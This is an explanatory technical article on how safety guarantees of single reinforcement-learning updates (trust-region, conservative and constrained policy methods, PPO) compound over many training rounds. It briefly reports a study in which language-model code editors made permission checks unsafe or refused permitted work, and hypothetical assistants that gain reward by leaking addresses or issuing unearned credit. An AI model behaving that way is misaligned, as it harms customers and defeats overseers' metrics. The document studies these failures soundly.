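# Which safety guarantees of a single policy update survive repeated training rounds

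## What a one-step guarantee says and how rounds combine

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, something scores the result, and an algorithm makes well-scored behaviour more likely. Developers use it for robots, game-playing programs and, with scores based on people's preferences, the language models behind chat assistants. They usually repeat the process. A company gathers data on how the current version behaves, scores that behaviour, updates the system, replaces the old version with the new one and starts again. Yet many mathematical arguments for the safety of such a system cover only a single update. Given the data, the scoring and the system's surroundings, they establish something about the updated version. How much of that result still holds after twenty or fifty updates depends on the kind of guarantee and on what has changed in the meantime.

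Suppose a retailer runs an assistant that answers customers' messages and can issue refunds, and its engineers update it every Monday. The assistant's *policy* is the rule that gives the probability of each action or response in each situation. A language model is a policy over text because it assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a conversation. Two customers with the same complaint may therefore get different answers, and questions about the assistant's safety are usually about how often it takes a particular action or gives a particular response.

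The *reward* is a number attached to behaviour, such as one point for settling a complaint and minus ten for paying a refund that the customer was not owed. An *evaluator* is whatever scores behaviour in training or testing, such as a formula, a person, a test suite or another model. Staff cannot score every conversation by hand, so a common choice is a *reward model*, which learns from comparisons between pairs of replies to predict which one people would prefer. The *interface* is what the policy can see and do, together with the software around it. This includes the standing instructions, the refund tool and its spending cap, the permission checks and the logs. A *training round* is one weekly cycle of collecting data, evaluating it, updating the policy and deploying the result.

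A *one-step guarantee* is a statement about the policy after one such update, which someone has proved or tested under stated conditions.

### The conditions, and the induction over rounds

The first of those conditions concerns data. To know whether a new policy will earn more reward than the old one, the engineers would need to average over the situations the new policy will meet, but they have only the situations the old policy met. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam et al., 2017) bounds the error from using the old situations instead, and the bound is small when the two policies behave alike. It applies to data from the policy about to be updated, so it does not cover logs from last March, which record situations that March's assistant produced.

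The same mathematics assumes a fixed reward function and fixed rules for what follows each action. In practice, the old and new policies must have the same evaluator and interface. A guarantee of staying within a safety limit also requires the starting policy to be within that limit.

Write π₀ for the original policy and π₁, π₂ and so on for its successors. Let C(t) stand for all the conditions at the start of round t, and G(t+1) for the guarantee about the policy that the round produces. The one-step result has the form "if C(t), then G(t+1)". To get the guarantee in every round, two more things have to be true:

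1. C(0) holds, so the first round starts in order.
2. Whenever C(t) holds, the round leaves C(t+1) in place.

The rest is ordinary induction. Nearly all the difficulty is in the second line, because a theorem about one update usually proves only part of it. In the idealised version of their method, Achiam and colleagues show that each update has a solution within the safety limits "as long as π₀ is feasible", meaning that the original policy was within those limits. The output of one round is therefore a safe starting point for the next. Someone has to re-establish the other conditions each round by collecting fresh logs, checking that the evaluator still scores the new behaviour correctly, and confirming that the tools still work as they did in testing.

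Developers can handle this by rerunning the same checks at every release. *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) describes an open software runtime whose developers did so. An automated check found that no action could bypass the safety controls, and this core property held through six further releases. The developers also had to write six new families of checks as the system gained memory, the ability to run many agents, and a loop for changing itself. The automated check covers every case only within a bounded model of the system, so its value depends on how closely that model matches the running code.

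A harder case is when the update procedure itself changes. "If C(t), then G(t+1)" is a theorem about one particular way of updating. If the engineers, or an AI system working for them, replace the algorithm that produces and selects new versions, the theorem no longer applies, and neither does any condition that depended on it. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) points out that when a system revises its own improvement mechanism, guarantees for the old mechanism need to be checked again for the new one.

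### What changes between rounds

*Distribution shift* is a difference between the data engineers used to train or test a system and the data it later encounters. A policy's own improvement can cause it. *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robots that learn from practice, gives the example of a robot that has learned to grasp reliably and now moves faster. Its model of physical contact is based on slower movements and may be wrong about the faster ones. The retailer would see a similar shift if customers found that the assistant handled simple refunds well and began bringing it disputed ones.

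An evaluator can fail by staying fixed as the policy changes or by changing between rounds, and correcting the first failure can cause the second. In another of the survey's examples, a weak grasping policy mostly misses the object, so a sensor that registers a lift is enough to tell success from failure. A stronger policy lifts the object every time but squeezes hard enough to damage it, and the same sensor still records a success. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (Gong, Bi and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates evaluator drift, a change in the criteria, from the distortion that a fixed but biased evaluator introduces when it selects updates. Adding a force sensor would realign the scores with the original aim, a secure lift without damage, but scores from before and after the change would no longer be on the same scale. Engineers who retrain a reward model every round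 face the same trade-off between keeping scores aligned with the aim and keeping them comparable across rounds.

An interface change can make a policy unsafe even when the policy itself isn't updated. *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied programs that check a user's permission before acting and that a language model repeatedly edits to make them more efficient. A typical edit stores the result of the permission check and repeats the check only when the version number of the user's access token changes. The edited program passes every initial test. But if the service then introduces delegated permission, which someone further up the chain can revoke without changing that number, the program keeps acting for users who have lost their access. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the editor, 22 of 24 programs became unsafe when the researchers introduced a new dependency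 of this kind. The original program, which checks permission on every request, stayed correct in every case. With other editors the results differed. Programs edited by Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to refuse permitted work instead, and those edited by Qwen3 Coder remained correct.

Developers may not notice such a change as it happens. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) warns that a claim about a deployed system "can lapse without an obvious failure", and lists causes including firmware updates, recalibrated sensors, new users and new tasks. It recommends that developers trace each change to the claims and tests it affects, without requiring full recertification each time. This is a sensible way to save work, provided that developers know what their claims assumed.

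### Four forms of guarantee

Even when every condition holds in every round, guarantees of different forms add up differently.

*Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) gives an idealised algorithm under which the expected total reward never falls from one iteration to the next. If each version is at least as good as the one before it, the twentieth is at least as good as the original, and no error builds up over the rounds. However, the guarantee is only relative. An assistant that goes from paying improper refunds in 30 percent of disputed cases to 29 percent has improved, even though it still pays them often.

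Combining guarantees across rounds also requires scoring every version with the same evaluator. Suppose the evaluator gives the first assistant 70 points and the second 72. The engineers then retrain the evaluator's reward model, and it now gives the second assistant 65 and the third 67. Each comparison shows a gain, yet the original evaluator might have given the third assistant 66, less than it gave the first. Gong and colleagues therefore compare consecutive versions under a common reference evaluator and a common environment.

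**Close to the last version.** A limit on how far behaviour can move in one round requires a measure of distance between probability distributions. The *total variation distance* is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each outcome:

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(i) − q(i)|

Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If last week's assistant approved a borderline refund 50 percent of the time and this week's approves it 52 percent of the time, the distance between them in that situation is 0.02.

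Total variation distances obey the triangle inequality, so the distance from the first policy to the third is at most the sum of the distances from the first to the second and from the second to the third. Twenty rounds of at most 0.02 each therefore allow a total of up to 0.4. An assistant whose approval rate rises by two percentage points every week reaches this limit after twenty weekly rounds, going from 50 percent to 90. If the weekly changes partly cancel, the assistant ends up nearer to where it started, but a safety argument has to use the upper bound. The probability of a harmful response could rise from 1 percent to 3 percent after a single round and to 41 percent after twenty. After fifty rounds the permitted total is 1, the largest value the distance can take, so the guarantee no longer rules anything out.

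The sum is less reassuring than it looks, for two reasons. First, training algorithms often limit the *average* distance over the situations that the old policy meets, and an average of 0.02 allows a complete reversal of behaviour in situations that make up 2 percent of conversations. The situations the old policy meets also change from round to round, so the averages do not simply add. Second, language models produce a reply one token, or piece of a word, at a time. *Rethinking the Divergence Regularization in LLM RL* (2026) states the constraint for text as a limit on the expected sum of the distances over all the tokens in a reply. Over 200 tokens, a distance of 0.0001 at each can amount to 0.02 for the whole reply.

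Most algorithms work with a different measure, the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*, or KL divergence:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(i) log(p(i)/q(i))

This is the average, under p, of the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities. It is zero when the distributions are identical and becomes very large when p gives real weight to something that q nearly rules out. It is not symmetric, and it does not obey the triangle inequality, so nobody can bound the total by adding up the weekly figures. The generous assistant shows how badly that goes wrong. Each of its twenty steps from 50 to 90 percent has a KL divergence below 0.002, and together they come to about 0.022. The divergence of the last policy from the first is 0.37, roughly seventeen times the sum. (Measured in the opposite direction, it is 0.51.)

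A safe way round this is to convert the KL limit into a limit on total variation distance, which can be added across rounds. Achiam and colleagues do this with Pinsker's inequality, which puts the total variation distance at no more than √(KL/2). A KL limit of 0.0008 a round thus keeps the total variation distance within 0.02 a round. The *reference policy* that the update is penalised for leaving also matters. Penalising departure from last week's assistant permits steady drift, which engineers can prevent by measuring every round from the original assistant instead.

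Engineers can set a fixed limit, such as no more than one improper refund per hundred conversations, and require every version of the policy to respect it. Because the limit is the same in each round, the guarantee is as strong at round twenty as at round one. The practical algorithm of Achiam and colleagues gives a slightly weaker guarantee, holding the expected cost to the limit plus a margin that grows with the permitted size of the update. They measure this margin from the limit itself, so it does not accumulate over rounds, provided that the algorithm still finds an update in each round that satisfies its estimate of the constraint.

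Some guarantees are **true with a stated probability**, because engineers work from samples, which can be misleading. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh let the user choose a performance floor and an error rate δ, and their algorithm returns a policy below the floor with probability at most δ. Any of the other forms of guarantee can be qualified in this way.

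If each of k rounds goes wrong with probability at most δ, the chance that at least one does is at most kδ, even if the rounds depend on each other. At 5 percent a round, this bound reaches 100 percent after twenty rounds. If the rounds were independent, the bound would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent, but successive rounds are rarely independent. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrected a printed bound of 2δ over k iterations to kδ. He added that it remained to be shown whether the formula for independent rounds applied to his method, since its trials share training data.

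If a process has no planned end, any constant error rate above zero eventually adds up to too much risk. *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) therefore requires the risks of all rounds to have a finite sum, which can be achieved by giving each round a shrinking share of a fixed error budget. A gate that rejected every update would trivially meet this requirement, so the paper also requires the gate to keep accepting useful updates.

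### Errors that compound and errors that shrink

Some losses are proportional to what is left. If each new assistant learns from its predecessor's conversations and loses 1 percent of the correct refusals its predecessor still made, then 0.99ⁿ of the original correct refusals remain after n generations, or about 60 percent after fifty. A test comparing any one generation with its predecessor would show only a 1 percent loss. This assumes that the loss rate stays constant and that nothing restores a lost refusal.

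Often something does restore it. Suppose that staff review removes half of the error that a version inherits, and that each update then introduces fresh error of 0.02. In general, if a fraction c of the old error carries over and each round adds at most b, then

e(t+1) ≤ c·e(t) + b

and for c below 1 the error settles at or below b/(1 − c). With c at one half and b at 0.02, that ceiling is 0.04, however many rounds follow.

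| Rounds | Total distance allowed at 0.02 a round | Share left after losing 1% a round | Error when half carries over and each round adds 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.02 | 99.0% | 0.020 |
| 10 | 0.20 | 90.4% | 0.040 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 81.8% | 0.040 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 60.5% | 0.040 |

Mathematicians call an update with c below 1 a contraction. Proofs that repeated retraining settles at a performatively stable model, one that is optimal on the data its own deployment produces, rely on the same property. When c equals 1 the errors add, and when c is above 1 they grow geometrically. Even below 1, the ceiling depends heavily on c. If 90 percent of the error carries over, the ceiling in the refund example rises from 0.04 to 0.2. If 99 percent does, the formula gives a ceiling of 2, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

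## Guaranteed improvement from conservative and trust-region updates

Policy iteration, which Ronald Howard published in 1960, produces a policy at least as good as the last in every round if the calculations are exact. It applies to a *Markov decision process*, which consists of states (the situations a policy can meet), actions, a reward for each action in each state, and fixed probabilities for which state comes next. A *discount factor* γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts about a third as much as an immediate one. The *value* of a state is the total discounted reward that a policy earns on average from that state onward. Multiplying this total by 1 − γ puts values on the same scale as a single reward, so if rewards lie between 0 and 1, values do too.

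Each round computes, for every state and action, the value of taking that action once and then following the current policy. The new policy takes the highest-valued action in every state, which is called a *greedy* update. An action's *advantage* is its value minus the current policy's average value in the same state. The greedy action's advantage is never negative, so the new policy is at least as good as the old one from every starting state. There are only finitely many ways to assign an action to each state, so the process eventually stops at an optimal policy.

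Nobody can do this for the retailer's refund assistant, whose states are all the conversations it might have. Engineers have to estimate values from samples, and a greedy update may then pick an action that only looks better. Suppose the estimate is wrong by at most ε in any state. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, give the standard bound on the damage: from any state, the new policy's value can be lower than the old one's by up to

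2γε/(1 − γ)

The factor of 2 appears because the error can make the new action look better than it is and the old one look worse at the same time. Dividing by 1 − γ accounts for the policy repeating the mistake at every later step. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.001, the policy can lose up to 0.018 in a round.

Twenty such losses would come to 0.36 if they simply added up, but they don't. Even an approximate greedy update moves the policy towards the optimum. If e(t) is the largest shortfall from the optimal value in any state, then

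e(t+1) ≤ γ·e(t) + 2γε/(1 − γ)

This is a contraction with c = γ, so the shortfall settles at or below 2γε/(1 − γ)², which is 0.18 in the example. An estimation error of 0.01 would raise this bound to 1.8, more than the whole range of rewards. *Approximate Policy Iteration Schemes* (Scherrer, 2014) gives a long-run bound of the same order, ε/(1 − γ)², for errors that are small only on average over the sampled states. That bound also contains a factor that grows as the states that policies can reach differ more from the sampled states.

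The ceiling limits how far a policy can fall short of the best one, but the next policy can still be worse than the last. Suppose the retailer's value estimate does not distinguish honest claimants from opportunists. A lenient assistant attracts opportunists, who fill the logs, and the estimate then favours refusing refunds. Once the assistant becomes strict, the opportunists leave, the logs contain mostly honest customers, and the estimate favours paying again. Greedy updates could switch the assistant between lenient and strict every Monday. Papini, Pirotta and Restelli (2019), in *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients*, point out that this *policy oscillation* matters most when a system learns while in use, because an intermediate policy can do harm even if the final one is good.

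### The performance difference lemma

Kakade and Langford's remedy starts from an exact comparison of any two policies. Follow the new policy step by step, and at each step add and subtract the old policy's value for the state it has reached. With r(t) for the reward at step t and s(t) for the state, this gives

V_new(s(0)) − V_old(s(0)) = Σ γᵗ · E[(1 − γ)·r(t) + γ·V_old(s(t+1)) − V_old(s(t))]

The added values cancel between one step and the next, leaving only the old policy's value at the start, which is on the left-hand side. The expression in square brackets, averaged over what happens next, is the old policy's advantage for the action that the new policy took. Write η for a policy's average value over the starting states. The *performance difference lemma* is then

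η(new) − η(old) = 1/(1 − γ) × (average advantage, under the old policy, of the new policy's actions in the states the new policy visits)

Exact policy iteration is an easy case because the new policy's advantage is at least zero in every state, so the average is too, whichever states the new policy visits. With estimates, engineers can usually establish only that a candidate's advantage is positive on average in the states that the old policy visits. An abrupt update can carry the policy into other states, where nobody has measured the candidate's choices and they may be bad.

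### Mixing in a little of a new policy

*Conservative policy iteration*, the algorithm that Kakade and Langford built on the lemma, therefore never replaces a policy outright. At each step the updated policy follows the new candidate with probability α and the old policy otherwise. Let A be the candidate's average advantage over the states that the old policy visits, and let ε now stand for the size of its largest average advantage, positive or negative, in any single state. Their theorem is

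η(mixed) − η(old) ≥ α/(1 − γ) × (A − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α)))

The old policy's own actions have an average advantage of zero, so in any state the mixture's average advantage is α times the candidate's. The probability that the mixture has not yet used the candidate after t steps is (1 − α)ᵗ, and in that case its states have the same distribution as under the old policy. Otherwise the distribution could be arbitrarily different, which lowers the mixture's expected advantage at step t by at most 2αε(1 − (1 − α)ᵗ). Summing the discounted advantages over all steps gives the formula. For small α the gain is proportional to α and the penalty to α², so if A is positive, a small enough step is guaranteed to improve the policy.

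With a largest reward R of 1, γ = 0.9 and A = 0.04, the step size Kakade and Langford recommend, α = (1 − γ)A/(4R), is 0.001. It guarantees a gain of at least A²/(8R), or 0.0002. The updated policy follows the candidate at one step in a thousand. Since performance cannot exceed 1, there can be at most 5,000 rounds with gains of this size. No advantage can exceed 1, so ε is at most 1. With ε at 1, the guaranteed gain vanishes once α passes about 0.0023, and for full replacement, α = 1, the formula permits a loss of 17.6, even though performance only ranges from 0 to 1.

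In practice A is an estimate. The full algorithm stops when the estimated advantage falls too low, and it draws enough samples in each round to keep the probability of any failure in the whole run below a chosen δ. It can divide δ among the rounds in advance because there are at most 72R² divided by the square of the chosen tolerance. With R = 1 and a tolerance of 0.04, that limit is 45,000 rounds.

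Conservative policy iteration needs many more rounds than ordinary approximate policy iteration. In Scherrer's comparison, the ordinary version takes about log(1/ε)/(1 − γ) rounds and the conservative version about γ/ε², where ε is the average error of the greedy step. Ignoring constants, that is 46 rounds against 9,000 when γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. But the conservative algorithm's final bound depends only on how well the samples cover the states that an optimal policy visits. The ordinary algorithm's bound depends on how well they cover the states that any sequence of policies might reach, and it can be arbitrarily worse.

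The theorem guarantees improvement only in an average over starting states, which limits its use for safety. An update that improves the assistant's handling of late parcels but worsens its handling of suspected fraud will still raise the average if late parcels are common enough. Kakade and Langford advise starting from a wide spread of states so that rare ones count toward the average. They add that no update can be relied on to improve both the average over this wider spread and the average over the states that users actually start from.

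### What the gains need in order to add up

As with any comparison between versions, the gains add up only if every round uses the same reward function and the same rules for what follows each action. Gains as small as those in the example leave little room for change. Suppose the engineers retrain the reward model, and no reward moves by more than r from its original figure. Any policy's performance then moves by at most r. A gain of 0.0002 under the new rewards guarantees only 0.0002 − 2r under the original ones, so a shift of 0.0001, a hundredth of one percent of the largest reward, uses it up. (If the reward depends on the policy, as it can in learning from preferences, the lemma itself fails.)

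Old data cause similar trouble, because A is an average over the states that the current policy visits. In the example, each round changes the policy in any state by at most 0.001 in total variation distance. With γ = 0.9, the distribution of visited states can shift by up to nine times as much. Advantages range from −1 to 1, so an average over states logged three rounds ago can be wrong by up to 2 × 9 × 0.003 = 0.054, which is more than the measured advantage of 0.04. The logged advantages are also relative to a policy that is no longer in use, which adds error.

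If these conditions hold, monotone improvement can serve as a safety property. Papini and colleagues reason that if the first policy is safe and no later one performs worse, all of them are safe. Their method adjusts the size of each update and the number of trials used to compute it so that improvement holds with high probability. They assume that the reward captures every kind of danger, which is a strong assumption for a deployed assistant. If the retailer's reward omits privacy, the assistant can earn a higher reward every week while disclosing more home addresses.

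### Trust region policy optimisation and PPO

A mixture also has to keep every candidate that has ever gone into it, so its memory grows with each round. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* removed this burden in 2015 by extending the theorem from mixtures to any new policy. In place of α, it uses the largest KL divergence between the old and new policies in any state. The idealised algorithm estimates the gain from the states that the old policy visits and subtracts a penalty of

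4γε/(1 − γ)² × (largest KL divergence)

where ε is the size of the largest advantage and values are plain discounted sums, without the factor 1 − γ. The result is a lower bound on the true gain. Keeping the old policy scores exactly zero, so the policy with the highest score cannot be worse than the old one.

The practical algorithm, usually called TRPO, departs from this proof in several ways. At γ = 0.9 the penalty is 360 times the largest advantage for each unit of divergence, which permits only tiny steps, so TRPO instead uses a fixed, looser limit on the divergence. It cannot check every state, so it limits the average divergence rather than the largest. It also estimates advantages from a finite sample and solves the optimization problem only approximately. An update will often still improve the policy, but the theorem no longer guarantees it. Achiam and colleagues later extended the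 same mathematics to safety limits.

Schulman and colleagues introduced *proximal policy optimisation* (PPO) in 2017. For each action in the data, PPO computes the ratio of the new policy's probability to the old one's. With a typical clip width of 0.2, the training objective stops increasing once a good action has become 1.2 times as likely, or a bad one 0.8 times as likely. Clipping removes the incentive to change the probability further but doesn't prevent it from changing. A neural network uses the same parameters in every situation, so an update prompted by one conversation can push probabilities in another well outside the clip range.

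*Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) explains that an idealised PPO provably improves in every round and converges to an optimal policy if there are finitely many states and actions, the advantages are exact, each update finds the true maximum, and the data cover every state. Real systems meet none of the last three conditions. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of both algorithms. Their theory is *tabular*, meaning it assumes a separate, accurate entry for essentially every state and action, but developers run the algorithms with neural networks that generalise from one state to another, often wrongly.

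### Long replies

Language models strain the theory further, because every token is an action and a reply can run to thousands of them. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculated how far the gain predicted from the old policy's replies can differ from the true gain. At each token, the bound multiplies the change in the choice of token by the change in the text leading up to it. The text can drift further with every token, so the total grows with the square of the reply's length. For 4,096 tokens and a KL divergence of at most 0.0001 at each, the classical bound on the error is

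4,096 × 4,095 × 0.0001 ≈ 1,677

The largest possible reward in their setting is 1.

Much of this excess comes from loose estimates. The classical calculation lets the distance between two distributions exceed 1, its maximum, and capping it at 1 lowers the bound to 113.8. Adding the KL divergences along a reply before converting them to a total variation distance tightens the bound further. The classical bound converts the divergence at each token first and then adds the distances, so the estimated drift in the text grows in proportion to its length. When the divergences are added first, the estimate grows only with the square root of the length.

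Tightening the bound further requires measurement. If divergence is large at a few tokens and negligible elsewhere, the divergence of the whole reply is far below 4,096 times the per-token maximum. In the example, it is 0.01, whereas the maximum would allow 0.41. Measuring total variation distances directly, instead of deriving them from KL, tightens the bound again.

| Method of bounding the error | Bound for 4,096 tokens |
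|---|---|
| Classical | 1,677 |
| Distances capped at 1 | 113.8 |
| KL divergences added before conversion | 35.0 |
| KL divergence of the whole reply (0.01) | 8.2 |
| Total variation distances of 0.005 per token and 0.05 per reply | 4.1 |

This is an improvement of about 400 times, but 4.1 still exceeds the maximum reward. If the predicted gain is below 1, as any true gain must be, an error of 4.1 still allows performance to fall from perfect to zero. Li and colleagues also derive an adaptive bound that replaces the maximum distance with the expected distance at each position. With the example's figures, this bound drops below 1 if the expected distances over all 4,096 positions sum to less than about 0.55. A useful guarantee for long replies is therefore possible only if the policy barely changes at most tokens and the developers can show this. They would also have to limit the change at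 the worst token, because the average change can stay tiny while behaviour changes completely after one rare opening sentence.

### When the generating and training software disagree

All of these bounds concern the difference between the policy that generated the replies and the policy that the update produces. In large systems, this difference is usually not zero even at the start of a round, when both policies have the same parameters. Developers generate replies with software built for speed, such as vLLM, and train with other software, such as PyTorch's FSDP. The two do the same arithmetic in different orders and at different precisions, which changes how results are rounded, and these small differences build up over thousands of tokens.

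The effect can be much larger in *mixture-of-experts* models, which send each token through only a few of many sub-networks. A rounding difference can change which sub-networks a token goes through. Li and colleagues describe how the token could then have a probability of 0.9 in one program and about 0.001 in the other. Many systems also generate replies with parameters that are several updates old. In either case the data do not come from the current policy, so the condition of fresh data fails within a single round.

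PPO's clipping can make this worse. If a token has become far more likely than the clip allows and the reply scored badly, PPO applies the full ratio to make the token less likely quickly. When the ratio is an artefact of rounding, this correction is huge and mistaken. Li and colleagues instead propose *Trust Region Masking*, which leaves a whole reply out of the update if the KL divergence at any of its tokens exceeds a threshold.

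Masking does not by itself supply the missing guarantee. The error bound requires the divergence to stay below the threshold in every context the model could reach, so if the method rejects any replies, the condition is false and the bound doesn't apply. A high acceptance rate is evidence that the condition holds, but the few rejected replies may be the ones where the predicted gain is most wrong. Li and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend using the acceptance rate, which should stay above 70 percent, as a diagnostic. They also prove a version that doesn't need the condition. It subtracts the rejection rate, the distance between the two policies over whole replies, and a bound on the error within the accepted replies, which is hard to keep small.

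The method also tends to discard long replies, because they have more tokens that could break the limit. If each token had a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking it, about 96 percent of 400-token replies would pass but only 66 percent of 4,096-token ones. This is a drawback for a model that needs long chains of reasoning to solve hard problems, and Li and colleagues propose variants that correct for length.

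Their experiments trained an eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics problems. Training with PPO's clipping became unstable, while training with masking stayed stable and the model kept improving on a competition test. However, the threshold was a divergence of 0.05, which is 500 times the figure in the worked example and too large for the theory to give a useful bound. The experiments are evidence that masking helps in practice with one model and one kind of task.

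### Proofs beyond the tabular case

Two recent lines of work prove something for systems that cannot store a separate entry for every state. Delgrange and colleagues study policies that learn alongside a *world model*, a learned simulation of the environment that works on a compressed representation of each state. Their theorem for finite problems keeps the ratio of new to old action probabilities between 2 − C and C, for some C between 1 and 2, and shows that values then rise in every round and converge to the optimum. For general problems they prove a weaker result. The true gain is at least the gain predicted by the world model, less a term for the model's errors:

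(average episode length) × (model error) × (1/(1/D − γ) + 1/(1 − γ))

D is the largest ratio of new to old probabilities, and the model error combines the average errors in predicting rewards and next states, measured on the old policy's data. With γ = 0.9, D = 1.05, episodes of 100 steps and a model error of 0.001, the term is about 2.9. The largest possible discounted total is 10 if no reward exceeds 1. The policy keeps improving as long as each update's predicted gain exceeds this term, which the engineers have to recalculate for every update. If they accept updates with smaller predicted gains, the permitted losses add up, and four rounds could use up the whole range of possible totals.

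The limit on D also helps keep the agent's representation of its surroundings adequate as the policy changes, as a small maze illustrates. The maze has an upper and a lower corridor, and the agent occasionally enters the lower one by chance. At the end of either corridor, moving right earns the same small reward. Moving up earns a large bonus in the upper corridor and a heavy penalty in the lower. As long as the agent always moves right, the two end cells have the same value, and PPO's network learned to represent them as the same place. With that representation, the best available policy was to keep moving right, which gave a return of about 4.8. Delgrange and colleagues' algorithm, DeepSPI, learned to represent the two cells differently and reached a return of about 8. A representation that is adequate for one policy can thus prevent the agent from detecting the next policy's mistakes.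 Their theory shows that small policy changes, together with accurate predictions, make this unlikely.

DeepSPI also scored higher overall than PPO on 57 Atari games, but the proof probably did not cover those runs. The theorem for general problems requires D to stay below 1/γ. At γ = 0.99, a common setting for such games, the ratio must stay below about 1.01, while PPO-style clipping usually allows 1.1 or 1.2 and doesn't strictly enforce that limit.

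Eshwar and colleagues instead change how the algorithm evaluates a policy. Their method, *reliable policy iteration*, selects the value estimate furthest from the previous round's, whereas ordinary methods are designed to find the one closest to the true values. The estimate must meet two constraints: no entry may be lower than in the previous round, and no entry may exceed the immediate reward plus the discounted estimate for what follows. Because of the second constraint, replacing every entry with that sum never lowers the estimate. Repeating the replacement leads to the policy's true values, so the original estimate can't be above them. A greedy update then chooses actions with higher estimates, so the estimate still meets both constraints at the start of the next round. The induction works for any kind of function used to represent the estimates, as long as the first estimate meets the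 second constraint. An estimate of zero everywhere does so if no reward is negative.

The result is a lower bound on performance that never decreases. The policy can still get worse from one round to the next, because its true value may start well above the bound and drop towards it. The conservative version of the algorithm has a bound for each step, but this too compares the new policy with an estimate of the old policy's value. Eshwar and colleagues acknowledge that comparing it with the old policy's true value would be better.

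The floor's usefulness depends on how close it is to the true values, and the exact method also needs a known model of the environment to check its constraints. In a stock-ordering problem with 50 states, the method reached better policies on average than conservative policy iteration, even though the older algorithm's value estimates were more accurate. For simulated robots, where no exact check is possible, Eshwar and colleagues replaced the constraints with a penalty during training. On a two-legged walker, the average final return was about 320, compared with about 200 for the standard algorithm they had modified. The value estimates mostly stayed below the returns the robots earned, but some rose above them early in training, so the floor was not guaranteed in those runs.

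## Safety limits and baselines carried from round to round

Engineers can check a new policy against a limit they fixed in advance or against the version it replaces. If the second check allows each version to be slightly worse than the last, the policy can keep getting worse over many rounds and still pass that check every time. This difference may not be visible in any one round, when the two checks can look equally strict.

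### A fixed limit on expected cost

Constrained policy optimisation, the method that Achiam and colleagues built by adding safety limits to TRPO, scores cost separately from reward. Each step has a cost, such as 1 for an improper refund, and J(π) is the expected discounted total of these costs under the policy π. (The total here is a plain sum, without the factor 1 − γ.) The engineers set a limit d. In each round the algorithm looks for the policy with the highest estimated reward advantage that meets two conditions. Its average KL divergence from the current policy must be at most δ, and its predicted cost must be within the limit:

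J(current) + (estimated change in cost) ≤ d

The estimate of the change uses the situations that the current policy visits, so it can be wrong about a new policy that visits others. Allowing for the largest possible error gives

J(new) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

where ε is the size of the new policy's largest average cost advantage in any state. With d = 1, δ = 0.001, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.05, the excess over the limit is 0.0447 × 0.9 × 0.05 / 0.01, or about 0.20. The expected cost after the update is therefore at most about 1.20.

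Suppose the first update uses up the whole excess, so the cost is 1.20. The next round starts from that measured cost, so the algorithm has to find a policy with an estimated reduction of at least 0.20. That estimate can again be wrong by 0.20, so the cost after the second round is still at most 1.20, and the same limit holds after round twenty. If the algorithm never measured the cost again and only added up its estimated changes, the errors would also add up, and after twenty rounds it could guarantee only a cost below about 5.

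The trust-region bound compares each policy's reward with the previous policy's rather than with a fixed level, so with the same figures it allows a loss of 0.20 in every round and 4 over twenty rounds.

The bound stays at 1.20 only if ε stays at or below 0.05. Engineers can't know ε before the update, since it depends on the new policy and is a maximum over all states, including ones nobody has sampled. The discount factor affects the bound even more. At γ = 0.99, with the other figures unchanged, the excess is about 22.

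The algorithm also has to start close enough to a policy that meets the limit. When no policy within reach of the current one does, the algorithm ignores the reward and takes a step aimed only at lowering the estimated cost. The bound does not cover these recovery rounds. An assistant whose cost started at 3 and fell by 0.2 a week would spend about ten weeks above the limit.

The excess does not accumulate because the algorithm estimates the cost in each round from new behaviour sampled from the current policy. If a sample understates the cost by 0.1, the bound for that round rises to 1.30, but the next sample replaces the mistaken estimate. Logs from an earlier version of the policy would not correct the error in this way.

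None of this helps if the cost function stops measuring the harm. Suppose the retailer counts improper cash refunds and then gives the assistant the power to issue store credit. The assistant could hand out unearned credit without adding to the recorded cost, which would stay within the limit every week. The limit also applies to an average, and a mean cost of 1 per conversation can result from a cost of 100 in one conversation out of a hundred and zero in the rest.

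Achiam and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots. In one task, a robot earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe zone. In another, it collected apples while avoiding bombs. In the simplest versions, the cost followed the limit almost exactly throughout training. An alternative method that gradually adjusts a penalty on cost usually ended within the limit but exceeded it during training. With a four-legged robot, this method roughly kept to the limit until around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose faster than the penalty. Fixed penalties were hard to set. On the same task, a penalty weight of 1 led to very large costs, and with a weight of 5 the robot never learned to earn any reward.

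Because the practical algorithm relies on approximations, the researchers added a safety margin. They increased the cost by the predicted probability of soon entering an unsafe state, using a predictor retrained every round. This addition is never negative, so keeping the increased cost within the limit also keeps the original cost within it. That holds however the predictor changes, even though a changing evaluator would normally make rounds hard to compare.

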